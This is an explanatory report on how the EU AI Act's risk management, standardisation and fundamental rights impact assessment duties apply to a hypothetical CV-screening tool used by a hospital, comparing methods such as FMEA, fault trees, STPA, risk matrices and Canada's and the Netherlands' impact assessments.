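The objection has more force if one interest dominates the drafting. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, argues that large technology companies are pushing for permissive standards while independent experts and civil society are short of people and money. According to its figures, as reported by Euronews, 54 of the 143 committee members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%, while civil society accounted for 9%. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two.

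The European Commission counters with a questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two figures cannot both be right for the same group. The difference may come from who answered the questionnaire, or from consultants who count as "independents" in one tally and as business in the other. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's membership list does not name employers and the Commission says it holds no official statistics on them.

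Numbers are also an imperfect guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays for part of this work. On average it gives the European consumer association in standardisation €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, both for standards in all fields, not just AI. A large technology company can easily afford to spend more than that on AI standards alone.

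#### The Ombudsman's request

In late 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission how a process without published minutes or a list of participants could be democratically accountable. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle of standardisation and pointed to the code of conduct that participants hear at the start of each meeting. That code restricts participants from revealing who the others are or whom they work for when they pass on what they heard.

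In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which exclude people with a conflict of interest. It argued that on this committee those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. It also said that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

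Anjinho, the current Ombudsman, was dissatisfied with the written answers. In April 2026 she asked for a meeting to establish whether the Commission can legally require more openness from the standards bodies. Her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made this request public two days later.

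The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act. The law already goes further for finished standards. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission considers that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it appears in the Official Journal. A rejected applicant or a union can therefore demand to see EN 18286, but has no such right to see the working drafts of prEN 18228 while the committee can still change them.

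## How are an AI system's risks identified and estimated?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the vendor of the CV-screening tool to find its risks, estimate them and reduce them to an acceptable level, but it prescribes no method for any of these steps. Most available methods come from safety engineering, where people usually notice accidents and can count how often they happen. A hiring tool can rank good applicants too low for years without anyone noticing, which makes almost every step harder.

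### The Article 9 cycle, applied to the CV tool

The European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as it stood after the Digital Omnibus, describes risk management as "a continuous iterative process" over the system's whole life. For the vendor, one round would look roughly like this:

1. Purpose and misuse. The vendor writes down what the tool is for, namely ranking applications that a recruiter then reads. It also lists the ways in which employers will predictably depart from this. A hospital might reject everyone who scores below 50, or use the scores to decide which staff to dismiss. Misuse in this sense does not require bad faith, only behaviour that the vendor could have expected.
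2. Identification. The vendor looks for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One is that strong nurses who trained abroad end up in the bottom half of the list.
3. Estimation. It works out how probable each harm is and how severe.
4. Evaluation. It decides whether it can accept the risk as it stands.
5. Treatment. If not, the Act sets an order of preference. The vendor first changes the design, for example by teaching the tool to recognise foreign qualifications. For what it cannot eliminate, it adds controls, such as a screen that makes recruiters open a few CVs from the bottom half. It also gives the hospital information and, where appropriate, training.
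6. Testing. It tests the tool against metrics and thresholds that it fixed beforehand, at the latest before the first sale.
7. Review. Data from hospitals that use the tool may reveal new risks or show that an estimate was wrong, and the vendor starts again.

Article 9(2) of the EU AI Act mentions foreseeable misuse in the step on estimating risks, but not in the earlier step on identifying them. A vendor cannot estimate a risk it has not identified, so it has to look for misuse from the start.

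Article 9(3) limits the risk assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Under Article 9(5), the vendor must also consider the knowledge, training and working context it can expect of its customers, and hurried recruiters are foreseeable. This weakens any argument that an understaffed personnel office is the hospital's problem. The vendor must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups, which could matter if the hospital uses it to select apprentices.

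### Finding the hazards

#### Checklists and taxonomies

The easiest way to start identifying risks is with an existing list. The AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is the best-known large one. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* described it, early on, as a living database of over 700 risks. The repository classifies risks by cause: whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. It also groups them into seven subject areas, such as discrimination, privacy and human-computer interaction. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, the AI Risk Atlas, by Bagehorn and colleagues, sorts risks by where they arise: in the input, during inference (when the model processes a case), in the output, or outside the technology.

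A vendor asks whether each entry could happen with its product, and to whom. For example, a recruiter's automation bias is a human, unintentional, post-deployment risk in the area of human-computer interaction. The vendor can use the 40 risk sources that Schnitzer and colleagues extracted from the Act in the same way. This work requires a few people who know the product but doesn't require data.

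Lists of known risks can remind people of ones they had forgotten, but they are too general to find a fault in a particular system. Any broad taxonomy includes discrimination, but a vendor could not learn from it that its tool fails to recognise nursing degrees from the Philippines. Schnitzer and colleagues note that taxonomies differ in scope, focus and detail, so the choice of list matters. When a list has hundreds of entries, people may also be tempted to just tick them off.

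#### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of the system. As *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes it, a team of experts goes through a design and records in a table how things could fail, with causes, effects and countermeasures. In the classic version, the team then scores severity (S), frequency of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D) from 1 to 10. The product of the three is the risk priority number, which determines what the team tackles first. For the CV tool, part of the table might look like this:

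| Part | Failure mode | Cause | S | O | D | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Loses a foreign qualification | Unfamiliar CV layout | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| Scoring model | Undervalues foreign training | Employers rejected such applicants in the past | 6 | 6 | 9 | 324 |
| List display | Shows an outdated ranking | Software fault | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI, covering failures that originate in data, models, connected tools, attacks, governance, and human and organisational processes. It also links each failure mode to an observable signal, which is useful because a model that has learned the wrong thing produces no error message. For the scoring model, the signal could be a fall in the share of foreign-trained nurses among those the hospital interviews.

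The second row shows where FMEA fits machine learning badly. The scoring model has learned exactly what the data contained, so there is no faulty component for an engineer to replace. FMEA also tends to produce short causal chains. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation* describes a 2023 comparison from manufacturing in which causes inferred from FMEA tables were less detailed than causes experts had listed, probably because FMEA aims more to cover every failure than to trace each one far back.

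Another weakness is that the scores depend on who is on the team. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to assign them with machine learning, including one that used 1,532 recorded failures and four automatically built models. According to the review, this approach is more consistent. But a model that learns from past scores can be consistently wrong, and the vendor of a new hiring tool has far fewer recorded failures to train it on.

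#### Fault trees

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top and works backwards through its causes, joining them with OR where any one cause is enough and with AND where several must coincide. If the causes are independent and their probabilities known, the probability of the top event follows:

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

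Suppose the top event is that a strong foreign-trained nurse gets no interview because of the tool. This requires both that the tool puts her in the bottom half and that the recruiter fails to find her there. The tool can put her there because the text extraction loses her qualification (say 6%) or because the model gives it too little weight (16%). The chance that at least one of these errors occurs is 1 − 0.94 × 0.84, or 21%.

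Suppose the vendor also knows from a trial that recruiters who read an unsorted pile overlook 20% of strong applicants. Multiplying 21% by 20% gives about 4%, but this assumes that the two errors are independent. The hospital's recruiter reads a sorted list from the top and relies on its order, so the tool's error makes hers more likely. If she overlooks 90% of the strong applicants in the bottom half, the true figure is 19%, more than four times as high.

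Much of the protection that providers promise for high-risk AI depends on a human checking the output, so this mistake is easy to make. Fault trees are still useful without numbers because they show where someone could step in. Irigoyen and colleagues report that Critch and Russell used them this way for society-wide AI risks, to explore accountability and possible interventions.

#### System-theoretic process analysis

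Researchers at MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for complex systems, where harm can arise even when no part has failed. STPA treats safety as a control problem. People, organisations and software constrain one another's behaviour, and they need feedback to do it well. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that an AI system can work exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

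The analysis has four steps, shown here for the CV tool:

1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, counts the loss of fairness as a loss. Here, the loss is that a qualified applicant has no fair chance, and the hazard is that the list misjudges applicants and nobody corrects it. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint: somebody must be able to detect and correct misjudgements.
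2. They draw the control structure. The vendor controls the tool through updates, the recruiter decides whom to interview, and the hospital's management controls the recruiter through targets and staffing. Arrows in the other direction stand for feedback.
3. They examine each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. Someone may omit it, take it when they should not, take it at the wrong time, or stop too soon. The recruiter may stop reading after 30 CVs. The vendor may install an update while a vacancy is open, so that early and late applicants get scores from different models.
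4. They write scenarios that explain why this could happen. The recruiter stops because management allows one hour per vacancy, and because she never learns anything about the applicants she did not read.

The most valuable result is that the finished diagram has no arrow from the rejected applicants back to the recruiter, the hospital or the vendor, so none of the three can learn from their mistakes. An FMEA could easily miss this because its first column lists parts, and missing feedback is not a part.

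Recent applications of STPA to AI are encouraging, but few concern anything like hiring. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the method can identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a hazard and derives the constraint that safeguards must keep pace with a model's actual capabilities. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) presents STPA as a way to design safety into a system early, before changes become expensive. Finding more causes is an advantage, but it does not show that the resulting safeguards prevent harm.

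STPA also takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) discusses the documentation a team must produce and maintain even for a system of five components, and proposes using language models for the repetitive parts. This could make the method practical for a small vendor, provided someone still reads what the model writes. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so the vendor needs another way to decide which scenarios matter most.

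### Putting numbers on the hazards

#### The risk matrix

The usual tool for estimating risks is the risk matrix. The vendor rates each hazard's likelihood and severity, multiplies the two ratings, and deals with the highest scores first. The scales below are invented but typical, except that they measure severity in lost pay to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Level | Likelihood, per strong foreign-trained applicant | Severity |
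|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Less than a week's pay |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1% | One month's pay |
| 3 | 1 to 10% | Six months' pay |
| 4 | 10 to 50% | 24 months' pay |
| 5 | Above 50% | Permanent exclusion from the profession |

Hazard A is the one from the fault tree: the nurse gets no interview and starts work elsewhere a month later. In hazard B, the tool wrongly marks her professional registration as invalid, other employers with the same tool turn her down too, and she is out of work for two years. Multiplying the probability by the loss gives the expected loss per applicant:

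| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (10 to 50%) | 2 (1 month) | 8 | 0.1 to 0.5 months' pay |
| B | 2 (0.1 to 1%) | 4 (24 months) | 8 | 0.024 to 0.24 months' pay |

Both hazards score 8, yet A could cost about 21 times as much as B, or B could cost 2.4 times as much as A. At the geometric mean of each range, A costs roughly three times as much as B.

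This happens because the levels are only ranks. Raising likelihood from 2 to 4 multiplies the probability by 50 to 100, and raising severity from 2 to 4 multiplies the loss by 24, but each change only doubles the score. The matrix can even put hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with level 3 on both scales scores 9, one more than A, although its expected loss may be as low as 0.06 months' pay.

The score is also a poor measure of how much a safeguard reduces risk. Cutting the probability of hazard A from 45% to 12% removes almost three quarters of the risk but leaves the score at 8. Cutting it from 11% to 9% lowers the score to 6, although almost nothing changes for applicants. A vendor that wants its risk register to look better therefore has a reason to prefer the second change.

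The score also depends on whether probability is estimated per applicant or per year. Suppose hazard B has a probability of 0.5% per applicant, and 100 strong foreign-trained nurses apply to the hospital each year. The chance that it happens to at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. Someone who estimates per year would therefore choose level 4 instead of level 2, and the score would double to 16.

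Expected loss also leaves out how losses are distributed. Among those 100 nurses, hazard A at 24% would cost 24 people a month's pay each, and hazard B at 1% would cost one person two years' pay. The totals are the same, but many people would consider the second outcome worse. Neither figure shows that the people who lose out all belong to the same group.

Practitioners still use the matrix because it is quick and needs no data. Lawyers, engineers and personnel staff can discuss risks using the same grid, and their scores provide a written record. The matrix also separates extremes well enough, since a hazard at level 1 on both scales is less urgent than one at level 5 on both. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that risk scoring was the norm for medical devices until 2010, and that manufacturers did not have to further reduce risks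 of low probability and low severity. A vendor that keeps the grid can at least write the estimated probability, the loss and the number of people affected next to each score.

#### Why the probabilities are so hard to get

The matrix assumes that somebody can tell a probability of 0.5% from one of 5%. For hiring tools, this is often impossible.

Few data exist on AI incidents. Public databases collect reported cases, and a nurse who never learns that a program ranked her too low cannot report it. Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without the number of times people used the systems. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by using incident data only to rank harms, ordering severity from mild to grave without estimating it precisely. The paper finds that harms are unevenly distributed, which could help regulators decide where to look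 first. But a harm that its victims seldom notice will rank low in any such exercise because cases are missing from the data.

Estimating the probability of a rare harm also requires a large sample. If a harm has not occurred in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is roughly 3/n. To show that hazard B affects fewer than 1% of strong foreign-trained applicants, the vendor would need about 300 cases with no occurrences. To show that it affects fewer than 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000. At 100 such applicants a year, the hospital alone would take three years to supply 300 cases and thirty years to supply 3,000. Someone would also have to find out what happened to each applicant.

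By then the figures would be out of date, for instance because the hospital has started to recruit in another country. People also react to the tool. Applicants find out which words raise their score, while recruiters who checked the bottom half carefully in the first month may have stopped by the sixth. Engineers can apply old failure rates to steel beams with more confidence, because what people believe about a beam does not affect how fast it fatigues.

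The hardest problem is that the records lack the most important outcome, which is how well the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose the hospital interviews 300 of its 2,000 applicants and hires 100, of whom 90 do well. The vendor can advertise a success rate of 90%. But nobody knows how many of the 1,700 people without an interview would have done well too, because the hospital's records would be the same whether it was 100 or 700.

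The hospital could estimate how many of the 1,700 are strong applicants by interviewing a random sample. If it interviewed 100 and judged 12 to be strong, the share of strong applicants in the whole group would be between about 7% and 20%, or roughly 120 to 340 people. This estimate is imprecise, but much better than none. The vendor would have to persuade a customer to conduct the 100 additional interviews. Article 9(7) allows providers to test in real-world conditions but does not require it.

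#### Indicators that measure the model

Another approach is to measure properties of the model itself. Giudici, Centurelli and Turchetta (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence risk measurement*, propose a set of Key AI Risk Indicators (KAIRI) for financial institutions, which use machine learning for tasks such as credit scoring. They translate the AI Act's requirements into four measurable principles: sustainability (meaning robustness), accuracy, fairness and explainability.

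The vendor could measure the CV tool's accuracy as the share of strong applicants it places in the top half, and its fairness as the gap in that share between home-trained and foreign-trained nurses. To measure robustness, the vendor could change the layout of each CV and record how far that CV moves in the ranking. For explainability, it could measure how much of a score comes from features a recruiter can understand. A computer can calculate these figures after every update, so they are well suited to the testing and review steps of Article 9.

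These indicators need test data in which somebody has already judged the applicants, and those judgements may reflect old prejudices. More importantly, an indicator measures a source of risk, not the risk itself. A gap of 9 percentage points is not enough to work out how many nurses lose an interview, because that also depends on how recruiters use the list. Banks that use such indicators for lending can at least track repayments on the loans they grant but, like the hospital, they cannot observe how the applicants they refuse would have done.

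#### Scenarios and proportionality

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, object that the AI Act fixes a system's risk class by its broad field of use, as if the circumstances hardly mattered. They want assessors to build concrete scenarios, and they borrow the framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, and from later work that extended it. A flood does more damage where more people live in its path and where the houses are weak. In the same way, they derive the risk of an AI system from four determinants, illustrated here with the CV tool:

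- the hazard, such as biased training data or an opaque model;
- the exposure, meaning what is at stake, here the applicants' livelihoods and their right to equal treatment;
- the vulnerability of the people exposed, for example nurses whose residence permits depend on finding a job;
- the response, meaning the safeguards that already exist, including other laws.

Each determinant has several drivers, which can add up, compound one another or set off a cascade. Drivers compound one another when, for example, a model fits its training data too closely and the data underrepresent a group. A cascade can start with an opaque model: recruiters cannot see why a candidate scored badly, so they do not correct errors, and the vendor never hears of them. Assessors should also consider risks from outside, such as unclear liability rules, and risks that regulation itself creates. For example, a ban on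 the tool could send the hospital back to hurried recruiters with their own prejudices.

In a second step, Novelli and colleagues test whether a risk class is proportionate, using a simplified formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

The variable I measures how strongly a risk class's restrictions interfere with the system's purpose, and Wₓ is the general weight of that purpose. C is the importance, in the scenario, of protecting the right that the system endangers, and Wᵧ is the general weight of that right. The suggested values are 1, 2, 4 and 16, with I set at 4 for the high-risk class and 16 for a ban. A result between 1 and 4 counts as balanced, and any other result suggests a different class.

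For the CV tool, suppose efficient recruitment has a weight of 2 and equal treatment a weight of 4. If protecting equal treatment is judged to be of "moderate" importance (C = 2), the high-risk class yields (4 × 2) / (2 × 4) = 1, which is just within the range, so the tool is lawful. Raising that judgement one step, to "severe" (C = 4), lowers the result to 0.5. The tool would then be prohibited, because only the ban falls within the range, with (16 × 2) / (4 × 4) = 2.

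Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can fix binding numbers for fundamental rights in advance, and they allow comparisons without numbers. Even their own examples use an importance of 8, which is not on their scale. For a vendor, the scenarios are more useful than the formula, because they require it to consider who is vulnerable and which safeguards already exist, which a matrix does not. The formula was mainly meant to help lawmakers choose between risk classes, and a vendor cannot use it to change the class the Act has assigned.

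### How much risk may remain?

Under Article 9(5), the vendor can stop reducing risks when the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable". The overall risk matters because small risks add up. If ten independent hazards each affect 2% of applicants, about 18% of applicants will be affected by at least one. The article does not specify a limit or who decides what is acceptable. In practice the vendor decides first, and a market surveillance authority or a court may disagree later.

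#### Three places to draw the line

The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. It took the phrase from medical device law but, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out, omitted that law's definition, which says that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. They feared that the Commission would read the phrase as strictly as it once had for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission had objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and the standards body later clarified that there was no room for "economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risks, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

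The final Act replaced the phrase with "in as far as technically feasible", which leaves the question open. The main candidates are a strict reading, under which cost is irrelevant; the British principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a provider may refuse a measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk; and an ordinary cost-benefit test. With invented figures, and a lost month of work valued at €3,000, the three lead to different duties for the vendor:

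| Measure | Cost | Lost months prevented | Value | Cost-benefit test | ALARP | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise common foreign qualifications | €50,000 | 600 | €1.8 million | Required | Required | Required |
| Collect more data on small groups | €300,000 | 50 | €150,000 | Not required | Probably required | Required |
| Build a separate model for each country of training | €3 million | 10 | €30,000 | Not required | Not required | Required |

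Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final text of the Act as a version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). He adds that if even state-of-the-art measures cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level, nobody should deploy the system. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recommended ALARP as a compromise while the Act was still under negotiation, because it favours caution and because risk managers already know how to apply it.

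It is probably the best reading of Article 9(5). A pure cost-benefit test is hard to reconcile with the words "technically feasible", and the final text omits the European Parliament's proposal that risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Under the strict reading, the vendor could never stop adding measures, since another is always feasible, and Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing them. But no court can have settled the question, because the duty does not apply yet.

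#### May a useful system be riskier?

A separate issue is whether the benefits of a system can justify its remaining risk. Safeguards can make a product less useful. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical device, which would be safer at low power but no longer work. Removing employment history from the CV tool's score might narrow the gap between home-trained and foreign-trained nurses but make the ranking worse for everybody.

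Ebers (2024) criticises the Act for relying too little on empirical evidence and for not providing for a risk-benefit analysis. Medical device law does provide for one, so a surgical instrument's dangers are weighed against its benefits to patients. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that considering benefits can also lead to a stricter result. If the CV tool saves the hospital only two hours of reading a week, a small remaining disadvantage for foreign-trained nurses may be too much, even if the vendor has taken every feasible measure to reduce it.

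All these tests work better for physical injuries than for discrimination. The table above assigns a value to lost months of work but has no entry for unequal treatment. Teichmann observes that the Act leaves the acceptable level of such harms to broad principles, the state of the art and future standards. If the tool's ranking amounts to unlawful discrimination, the vendor cannot make it lawful by judging the risk acceptable under Article 9.

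#### Who decides?

The vendor pays for every additional safeguard, while the applicants bear the remaining risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warn that commercial providers have an interest in settling doubts in favour of lower costs. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union’s AI Act*, criticise the Act more broadly for delegating critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective means of redress.

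The vendor must fix metrics and thresholds before testing. This offers some protection, because the vendor cannot lawfully run twenty fairness metrics and then present the most favourable one as the criterion. But the vendor still chooses the thresholds itself. The draft standard on risk management may prescribe a procedure for choosing them, though a standard that covers every kind of high-risk AI can hardly specify what gap between two groups of nurses is tolerable.

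Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted regulators to give detailed guidance and people affected by a system to have a say. The Parliament had proposed involving "experts and external stakeholders" when relevant, but the final Article 9 omits those words. Before setting the threshold, the vendor could still ask a nurses' association what gap its members would accept. The article does not require this, and the vendor could choose 5 points even if the association answered "none".

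## How are effects on people's rights assessed?

The vendor assesses the risks of the CV-screening tool wherever employers might use it, but does not know who applies to this hospital, how many CVs the recruiters have time to read, or what happens to a complaint. Article 27 of the AI Act therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) of their own use of a system. These rights are set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and include equal treatment, privacy and the right to an effective remedy.

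### What Article 27 requires

Most private employers do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), because the duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page shows that the law also exempts critical infrastructure systems listed in Annex III, such as software that helps to run a water supply. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) write in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* that the duty covers most deployers of high-risk systems, which probably overstates its reach.

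An FRIA has six elements:

1. the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose;
2. the period and frequency of use;
3. the categories of people and groups whom this use is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed in its instructions;
5. how the deployer will put human oversight into practice;
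6. what it will do if a risk materialises, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Only the fourth element involves an assessment in the usual sense, and the article gives no method for it. The sixth deals with harm that has already occurred. The list does not require the hospital to compare the tool with other ways of selecting staff, or to decide whether the risks are acceptable. The hospital could complete the FRIA, accurately describing a serious risk and setting up a complaints desk, and start using the tool the next day. Equality law would still apply to the results.

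The hospital does not have to consult applicants or their representatives either. The European Parliament wanted to give equality bodies and other interested parties six weeks to comment. The final text omits this requirement, although *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as part of the duty.

The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment by the provider. Reuse is sensible for a hospital group that uses the same tool in the same way at five sites. But it also gives vendors a reason to offer every customer a ready-made assessment, which would defeat the purpose unless someone adapted it to the local applicants. The deployer must update the assessment when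 it considers that any of the six required elements has changed.

The hospital notifies the market surveillance authority of the results on an official form but does not need the authority's approval. If the hospital counts as a public authority, its entry in the EU database must include a summary of the results, which applicants could read.

### The overlap with data protection

The hospital will probably have to write a similar document anyway. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in ways likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, Pandit and Rintamäki (2024) count 25 high-risk conditions in Annex III and find that a DPIA is necessary in 22 of them and may be necessary in the other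 three.

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Any organisation that decides why and how to process the data | Certain deployers |
| People covered | Those whose data the organisation processes | Everyone whom the use is likely to affect |
| Necessity and proportionality | Mandatory part | Not mentioned |
| Views of affected people | Sought where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Safeguards | Measures to address the risks | Human oversight, and measures for when harm occurs |
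| Role of the authority | The organisation must consult it if a high risk remains; it can stop the processing | Receives the results |

In principle, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) protects a job applicant better than a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in several respects. The DPIA requirement also applies to the supermarket chain, which does not have to carry out a FRIA. As Pandit and Rintamäki point out, the "rights and freedoms" in the GDPR include all fundamental rights, so a DPIA for a hiring tool should address discrimination as well as privacy.

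In practice, the standard examples of risk in a DPIA are illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to it and loss of it. The CV tool can put a good nurse at the bottom of the list without any of these happening. A DPIA also starts from the people whose data a system uses. Rintamäki and Pandit (2024), in *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, found this limiting when they tried to describe an FRIA with an existing data protection vocabulary. Its category of "data subject" did not fit everyone whom an AI system affects, so they proposed widening it or adding a broader one. At the hospital, the broader group would include patients on a ward that stays short of nurses because the tool has ranked good ones too low.

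The original Article 27(4) required the FRIA to "complement" an existing DPIA, but it was unclear what this meant. The European Union's Digital Omnibus replaced that wording in July 2026, and a deployer may now cross-refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The hospital still has to write the parts of the FRIA that its DPIA doesn't cover.

Some organisations may prefer a single form. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* starts with one description of the project and the AI system, then checks whether each assessment is necessary. It puts proportionality and the opinion of data subjects in the DPIA part. A hospital that gives the DPIA to its data protection officer and the FRIA to its personnel department should make sure that each reads the other's work.

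### The official questionnaire

The AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act, must supply the form for the FRIA but has published only a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced the draft on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and member states, contributed to the draft. A draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out an FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

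The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems and asked them to apply by 4 December. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, which leaves less than eleven months after the consultation to revise the form, publish it and build the planned online version. Deployers will have to use the final form, so its questions will probably determine what most FRIAs contain. The draft follows the six elements of Article 27(1) and therefore has no obvious place to ask whether the hospital needs the tool at all.

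### Ways of reaching a judgement

Besides a form, the hospital needs a way to judge how serious a risk is. Older methods are only a partial guide. Lewis and colleagues note that these methods, such as gender equality and disability assessments, usually cover one right or a group of related rights. The preamble of the AI Act mentions 17 rights, which correspond to 23 articles of the Charter, but Lewis and colleagues think AI could affect all the other Charter rights too.

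#### Adding up points

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment for federal departments is a scored questionnaire. Recent versions have about 65 questions on risk and 40 on safeguards. Officials answer questions about the reasons for automation, the data and the algorithm, how the decision affects people's rights, health and finances, and whether those effects are reversible. Each answer earns points. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale.

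The level has legal consequences. At levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the system needs more demanding review and more senior approval. The department must publish the result.

Good safeguards can lower the level. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. This would lower a score of 55%, which is level III, to about 47%, which is level II. A department that consults widely and documents its data well could therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision-maker, even if neither step made the decisions more accurate.

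The Canadian method is quick, and two officials who give the same answers get the same result. It also links the result to specific duties, which Article 27 does not. But the total combines effects on different interests, so someone who reads "level II" cannot tell which of them caused concern.

#### Rating each right separately

Other methods rate likelihood and severity for one right at a time. Pandit and Rintamäki consider the ALIGNER template the most prominent early example. An EU-funded research project developed it for police use of AI. Assessors go through a list of specific issues, rate how likely and how severe each one is, and derive a risk level.

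The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has developed a more general version. In his note *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) advises researchers who apply for EU funding and describes his method as aligned with the AI Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method has four levels each for likelihood and severity, uses no numeric scores and does not average across rights. Rijo's headline is a little misleading, because Mantelero's note carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance.

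In Mantelero's earlier published work, likelihood combines the probability of harm with the share of people exposed to it, and severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. The assessor looks up each combination in a small grid, much like a safety engineer's risk matrix, but each right keeps its own result, so a low risk to privacy cannot hide a high risk of discrimination.

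The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free desktop program for deployers for rating four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026) in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. This would save a small hospital the cost of designing its own form, but someone there would still have to know enough about the applicants to choose the ratings.

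#### Structured discussion

The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) relies more on discussion than on ratings. Researchers at Utrecht University developed it in 2021, before the AI Act existed. Managers, lawyers, data specialists and the people who will use the system meet to answer questions about its purpose, data and use. They can invite representatives of the people affected.

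The last part of the FRAIA assesses effects on rights in a familiar legal order. The group identifies each right at stake and any specific legislation on it, and decides how seriously the system interferes with that right. It then discusses whether the system serves a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and whether the benefit justifies the interference. At the hospital, a recruiter might mention in this discussion that nobody reads past the thirtieth CV, which the vendor's documents would not show.

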